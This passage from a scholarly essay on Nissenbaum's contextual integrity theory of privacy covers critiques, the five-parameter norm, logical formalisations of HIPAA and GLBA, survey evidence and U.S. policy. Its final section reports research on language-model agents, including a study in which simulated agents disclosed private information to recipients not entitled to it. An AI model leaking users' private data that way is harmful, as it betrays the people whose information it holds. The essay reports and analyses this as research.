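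Van de Poel was criticising O'Neill's general theory, but his point about power also applies to privacy, and Nissenbaum had already discussed it in 2019. She admitted that critical theorists might call her settled compromise a fiction, since practices often last because powerful people favour them. She hoped that her method of evaluation was "as likely as any to reveal the tyranny of convention". She also changed the method so that an evaluator no longer has to find an older practice for comparison, and can instead map the new flows of information and directly assess the interests, values and purposes at stake.

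The change answers the objection better than the hope does. It lets an evaluator examine a practice that everyone has grown used to, which greatly weakens Austin's argument. But in such cases the evaluator can no longer rely on existing norms for a verdict and has to make a judgement about values, and critics had already questioned how far people could agree on those.

### Would careful analysts agree?

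Rule (2019) argued in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents* that norms about personal information are volatile and highly contested, and that thinkers tend to adopt whichever interpretation suits the views they already hold. He thought this flexibility partly explained why the theory appealed to policymakers who wanted to defuse conflicts between privacy advocates and companies. In a passage Diamantis quotes, Rule found it unreasonable to expect analysts, "however conscientious", to reach the same conclusions from the same facts. The legal scholar Michael Birnhack had made a similar point in 2011, writing that the procedure looks neutral but many of its stages require moral judgements that depend on "the eyes of the beholder".

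Prégent shows that people can disagree even about what the norm is. American librarians' professional code requires them to keep borrowing records strictly confidential. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the USA Patriot Act allowed the government to obtain those records. An evaluator who treats the code as the prevailing norm will object when officials ask to see what someone has borrowed, while one who starts from the Act will find nothing unusual in the request. Appealing to the purposes of a library may not resolve the disagreement, because someone who fears another attack may rank security above free inquiry.

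Prégent finds the same problem with purposes in medicine. For Nissenbaum, the aims of American health care include relieving suffering, curing illness and promoting health. Prégent replies that much of the system runs on a free-market model, so an evaluator could argue that its dominant values include efficient diagnosis and getting drugs to market quickly. On that view, a drug company that wanted patients' records would have a better case than Nissenbaum allows.

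In 2019 Nissenbaum called purposes the most important aspect of a context and often the most contentious. People may agree that medicine should prevent and cure disease, she wrote, and still disagree about whether prevention or cure matters more. But she did not say how an evaluator should settle such disputes. Diamantis surveyed papers by Nissenbaum and her regular co-authors, a group of at least 55 people, and found that only six cited the critics he discusses and only one acknowledged a criticism.

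If Rule requires every careful analyst to agree, few moral theories could meet his standard. People who disagree about the purpose of medicine can still agree that employers should not receive diagnoses. His stronger point is that evaluators can choose the norm or purpose that gives them the answer they wanted. The 2004 article called for a "reliable" way of evaluating contested cases, and the theory does not provide one when people dispute a context's purposes. It does require evaluators to state which purpose they are relying on, so others can challenge the choice.

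### The test in court

Diamantis asks who would benefit from this uncertainty if judges adopted contextual integrity as a legal rule. He uses legal realism, which tries to predict what courts will actually do. He imagines a neutral judge who wants to apply the theory well in a case between a company that collects data and a person who objects.

The judge first has to decide what the context is. Nissenbaum treats Facebook as a place where friends meet, so the norms of friendship apply. But people also use Facebook to buy and sell goods and organise political campaigns, and the company's lawyers can describe it however best helps their client. The judge then has to weigh values such as autonomy, efficiency and security, which the theory does not rank. Diamantis concludes that hardly any case would be clear-cut. A company that never disclosed what it was doing would at least violate a rule based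 on consent.

Vague and complicated rules favour the side that can spend more on lawyers and experts. Companies also have more consistent aims than scattered individuals, and they appear in court repeatedly. They design the platforms on which the disputed contexts develop. They also write the privacy policies, which a judge may well turn to when there is little other evidence of what the parties expected.

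Diamantis's most original argument is that judges' mistakes would reduce privacy over many cases, even if the judges were unbiased. If a judge wrongly forbids a harmless practice, the company can alter it slightly and try again. To block it, someone else would have to bring a new case and get the same mistaken ruling. But if a judge wrongly permits a harmful practice, the company carries on, people get used to it, and it becomes part of the norm that judges apply in later cases. The people it harms cannot easily force the courts to reconsider, because they have no practice of their own to alter. Precedent would not help much, because a ruling about one context gives little guidance about another.

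This is a prediction about a rule that courts have not generally adopted, and Diamantis does not test it against decided cases. He may also overstate how permanent the errors would be. A privacy loss that has become normal can sometimes be reversed, as when Congress restricted the sale of drivers' records after years of open access. His comparison also makes consent look better than it is, because a company that has failed to disclose a practice can usually fix the problem by adding a paragraph that few customers will read. Even so, the asymmetry he describes is real, and companies could exploit it by deliberately causing the gradual shifts that Nissenbaum conceded in 2010.

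Diamantis writes that contextual integrity may still be better than every rival, and that it might erode privacy more slowly than the theories that already influence American law. Birnhack (2024) defends a rival theory in *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)*. He argues that people should decide for themselves whether, when and how to disclose their data, although he accepts that they have little control over it in practice.

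Diamantis also suggests some repairs. Judges could describe each context from the point of view of one party, such as the person whose data is at stake. Nissenbaum could rank the values, perhaps putting individual dignity first unless the stakes for efficiency or security were very high. Or the theory could include a few absolute prohibitions, for instance on facial recognition in public places, that would hold even if people got used to the practice. Diamantis doubts that the result would still be recognisable as contextual integrity. The absolute prohibitions seem the most useful repair, because only they would stop a slow change in norms from making a practice acceptable. They would also depart the most from the 2004 article, in which Nissenbaum tied every prescription to a particular context.

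## From two norms to five parameters: later versions, tests and uses

Diamantis suggests absolute prohibitions that would apply in every context, whereas Nissenbaum moved after 2004 towards norms that specify in more detail who may send what to whom. The 2004 article had one kind of norm for what people may reveal and another for where the information may go afterwards. In 2007 Nissenbaum explained that efforts to formalise the theory had shown that the type of information and the terms of its transfer are both variables within a single norm.

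### One norm with five parameters

The single norm has five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information flows). Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, illustrated them with a mortgage application. A home buyer signs a waiver that lets her bank obtain her credit report from the credit bureau Equifax. The buyer is the subject, Equifax the sender and the bank the recipient. The type of information is whatever a credit report contains, and the transmission principle is that the subject has signed a waiver. The paper groups the subject, sender and recipient together as "actors" and so counts three parameters instead of five, but the content is the same.

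In the later form, the 2004 norms about a patient's symptoms and family illnesses become two complete norms:

| Parameter | Patient tells doctor | Doctor consults a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient and her relatives | The patient and her relatives |
| Sender | The patient | Her doctor |
| Recipient | Her doctor | Another doctor |
| Type of information | Symptoms and family illnesses | The same, without the patient's name |
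| Transmission principle | In confidence | To help with the diagnosis |

The five-parameter version lists the subject of the information separately from the sender. A patient who lists her family's illnesses, for example, is also telling the doctor about her mother, who may not know about the conversation. The separate entry makes an evaluator ask whether the mother's interests count. The 2004 norms make her easier to overlook because they concern information that someone reveals, and readers can easily assume that the information is about the person revealing it.

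The later form also allows a more exact reply to the argument that anyone may watch what happens in public. A company that installs a street camera can point out that passers-by already see the same people. Nissenbaum replied in 2019 that the transmission principle, at least, has changed. People on a street can see who is looking at them, but not who is watching through a camera.

Consent becomes one transmission principle among many. Others include confidentiality; compulsion, as when a witness testifies under oath; and reciprocity, which friends expect of each other but patients do not expect of doctors. Nissenbaum therefore thinks it is a mistake to equate privacy with control, which is only one possible condition on a flow of information. Changing another parameter can change which condition is right. In lecture slides from 2025, Nissenbaum gives the rule that schools must tell parents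 about their children's academic progress, then asks whether a university would need the student's permission.

One entry in the table, "to help with the diagnosis", fits awkwardly because it limits what the second doctor does with the information after receiving it. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who worked on formalising the theory, urged Nissenbaum to add the use of information as a parameter. By 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded", because a firm that may not receive certain data from another firm can get the data by buying that firm.

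### Norms that a computer can check

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, expressed parts of the theory in temporal logic. This logic can represent what has already happened and what must happen later. The paper's norms either allow a transmission (positive norms) or forbid one (negative norms). The logic could express many of the privacy rules in three American statutes: HIPAA (medical records), COPPA (children's data online) and GLBA (financial institutions).

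DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, developed a related logic and used it to write out all the parts of those two laws that concern transmission. Their central formula defines when a transmission is lawful:

maysend(p₁, p₂, m) = (φ₁⁺ or φ₂⁺ or …) and (φ₁⁻ and φ₂⁻ and …)

Here p₁ is the sender, p₂ the recipient and m the message. Each φ⁺ is a positive norm and each φ⁻ a negative one. In words, p₁ may send m to p₂ if and only if the transmission satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm.

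Suppose a clinic wants to send a patient's psychotherapy notes to another clinic that is treating her. HIPAA allows clinics to disclose health information for treatment, so the transmission satisfies a positive norm. But HIPAA also has a negative norm that forbids disclosing psychotherapy notes without the patient's authorisation, with a few exceptions. Without her authorisation or an exception, the clinic may not send the notes, however many positive norms the transmission satisfies. Barth and colleagues had conjectured that prohibitions take precedence in this way, and DeYoung and colleagues found that this matched the intent of both laws.

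Temporal logic is useful because many privacy rules refer to the past or the future. A hospital normally has to let a patient opt out before it lists her in its directory. If she is in a coma, it can list her first, but it must offer her the choice as soon as practicable.

DeYoung and colleagues estimated that 12 of the 15 GLBA clauses and 47 of the 84 HIPAA clauses could be enforced with little or no auditing of individual transmissions. Other clauses depend on people's beliefs. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital report a death to the police if it suspects a crime, and an auditor cannot tell from a log of messages whether the suspicion was genuine.

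The logic also provides no way to judge whether a rule is good. DeYoung and colleagues point out that they use "norm" to mean a legal clause written as a formula, which need not match an appropriate social norm. If a statute allows hospitals to sell diagnoses, the formula will allow it too. The formal work therefore made the descriptive half of the theory much more precise but did not change the test by values.

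### Do people judge by context?

The theory assumes that people's expectations depend on details such as who receives the information. Martin and Nissenbaum tested this in *Measuring Privacy* (2016) with a factorial vignette survey, in which researchers describe many short situations and systematically vary the details to see which ones affect people's answers. Nissenbaum's 2025 slides give a sample question for such surveys, which asks whether it is acceptable for a professor to tell the department chair about a student's poor attendance without the student's consent, with answers on a scale from −100 to +100.

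In *Measuring Privacy*, 569 respondents rated how well vignettes met their privacy expectations. The vignettes differed in who received the data and what the recipient used it for. Martin and Nissenbaum also repeated the main parts of two older kinds of survey. One asks people how sensitive various types of information are. The other, devised by the privacy scholar Alan Westin, sorts people into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned".

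Who received sensitive information and how they used it strongly affected how well the vignettes met people's expectations. Westin's categories mattered relatively little. On average, even the "unconcerned" rated the vignettes as failing to meet their expectations, and people in all three groups largely agreed about what violates privacy.

This result is good evidence that a list of sensitive types of information is a poor guide to what people will object to, though sensitivity may still matter. It supports the five parameters only in part, because use is not one of them, and if anything it strengthens Datta's case for adding use.

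Martin and Nissenbaum also wanted to explain why people say they care about privacy but readily join frequent-flyer programmes and fill in online forms. They argue that general survey questions leave out the details that people base their decisions on. This explanation is plausible, but the vignettes also record what people say, so they cannot show that people would act on their judgements.

The agreement among respondents partly counters Rule's complaint that norms about personal information are highly contested. But a survey of people's expectations cannot settle which ones deserve protection.

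Another study by the same pair is relevant to the problem of privacy in public. According to Nissenbaum's slides, respondents cared about where data came from even when it was available in public records. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that people have strong expectations about some of these records, such as those showing whether someone voted in the last election.

### Web search and the library

Nissenbaum's 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, built the parameters into a procedure. As Prégent describes it, an evaluator compares the actors, types of information and transmission principles in a new practice with those in the entrenched one. Any departure counts as a prima facie violation and leads to the test by values. Nissenbaum later said that she had not emphasized the purposes of contexts enough in the book.

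The procedure compares a new practice with an entrenched one, but some new practices have no obvious counterpart. Nissenbaum had already noticed in 2007 that it was hard to say what context people are in when they search the web. In the book, she compared searching the web with searching a library's catalogue and reference books. Both the web and the library are public repositories of knowledge, so she concluded that search companies should keep the queries they log as confidential as librarians keep borrowing records.

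Prégent objects that this comparison undermines the theory's reasoning. Nissenbaum trusts a context's norms because they developed together with its purposes over a long time in a particular society. The library's norms have no such history on the web, so it is unclear why they should have authority there. Prégent adds that an evaluator could pick a different comparison. Newspapers, magazines, television and the Yellow Pages also provide the public with information, and their norms favour open access. By that standard, a search company's logs might not appear to depart from any norm.

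The magazine example is weaker than it looks, because open access describes how articles reach readers, not what a publisher may do with a record of who read them. The point about history is harder to dismiss, but Nissenbaum could accept it and still argue from the purpose of library confidentiality. Confidential borrowing records help people read and inquire freely, and people who search the web have the same need. On this reading, the library gives a reason for confidentiality, but the evaluator must still show that the reason applies to search.

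Diamantis argues that comparing Google to a library can also be used against privacy. When he took his son to get a library card, he had to hand over his driver's licence, and using a false one would have been a felony. If Google is like a library, he says, it could demand the same identification before running a search. He also doubts that Google would accept the comparison in court. The company could describe the people who search as consumers of its services or as a product for its advertisers, and the advertisers and the owners of the websites in the results would have their own descriptions.

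An argument from purpose can deal with the driver's licence, because a library needs to know who has its books and a search engine lends nothing. But the argument can't settle whose purposes define the context, since people search to learn something and Google runs the search to sell advertising.

### When no norm fits

By 2019 Nissenbaum accepted that it may be impossible to find an entrenched norm that fits a new flow. One of her examples is mobile health, where some step counters record features of a person's gait that can reveal the early stages of muscle and bone problems, and the data pass through several new kinds of company. She conceded that the theory cannot settle such cases quickly, but thought it did no worse than other accounts that draw on social norms.

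An evaluator then has to go straight to the test by values, which she sketched for targeted advertising. The practice benefits advertising networks while arguably harming the people they profile. Researchers have shown that it discriminates unfairly by gender and race. There is also growing evidence that it makes consumers trust online commerce less, so it may damage the marketplace it is supposed to serve.

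This step is necessary because, in the same paper, Nissenbaum counts a flow as appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its context "or at least" does not contravene them. A flow that no norm covers cannot contravene one, so without the evaluation every unprecedented flow would count as appropriate.

Prégent argues that the evaluation also fails for sufficiently disruptive technologies, such as civil aviation, the contraceptive pill and the World Wide Web, because they change a context's values along with its norms. The theory could then judge them only in retrospect. Her argument seems too strong as a general claim. The web greatly changed how people look for medical advice, but they still wanted medicine to cure disease.

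### "Respect for context" in Washington

In February 2012 the Obama White House published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights with seven principles. Six resembled older codes of fair information practice. The new one was "Respect for Context", under which consumers could expect companies to handle their data in ways that fit the context where they had provided it. This principle sounded like Nissenbaum's theory. The plan won cautious support from groups that rarely agreed, including Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

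Nissenbaum suspected that they agreed only because "context" could mean so many things. In comments on the policy from companies and others, she found four meanings: a technical platform, an industry, a company's business model, and a social domain such as medicine or education. AT&T, for example, wanted companies to be free to describe their uses of data in broad categories such as "for marketing purposes". If the business model defines the context, a company can respect the context by doing whatever it had planned.

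She argued that only the last meaning, her own, would change anything. This is convincing against the business-model reading, since a purpose that a company chooses for itself can hardly restrain it. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011), she had already called for substantive norms about what websites may collect and share, because people cannot understand everything relevant when they click to consent. But reading "context" as a social domain would still have left regulators to decide which domain a search engine belongs to.

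### Computer science and AI agents

Computer scientists have adopted the framework's parameters more readily than its evaluation. *Contextual Integrity through the Lens of Computer Science* (2017), a review of computing research that uses the theory, identified many gaps in the theory and many places where it could be more practically useful. Diamantis observes that many of the theory's supporters in computer science and law stop once they have identified the norms. Others do evaluate, but use a narrower set of values from their own discipline. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, report a similar pattern in research on how people use computers, where studies mostly identify appropriate flows and rarely use the full framework to evaluate them.

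Research on language models and AI agents also tends to use the five-parameter version. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes contextual integrity as the de facto standard framework for reasoning about privacy expectations in this field. Evaluating the norms themselves is much less common. *Capable but Careless* (2026) introduces a test for agents that operate ordinary computer applications. It scores whether the information they disclose is appropriate under each scenario's norm, which it takes as given. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that a true analysis would also consider roles, values and functions, and that neither laws nor users' stated preferences are an adequate substitute. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) defends partial use, arguing that even partial adherence can make agents more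 trustworthy.

Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, studied disclosure in simulated conversations between two language models, one holding private information and the other seeking it. They varied the situation, the holder's disposition and way of making decisions, and the underlying model. The holders shared information with rightful recipients who needed it, but also with people who were not entitled to it. Agents that act for a user in several contexts at once are a harder problem, because it may be unclear in advance which norms apply. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory for such agents. One position is that it should be discarded because there are no settled norms to reason from. An evaluator could still use Nissenbaum's 2019 method, even before there are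 norms for agents. If an agent ordering groceries told the shop about its user's diagnosis, the evaluator could ask what the disclosure did for medicine or for shopping.
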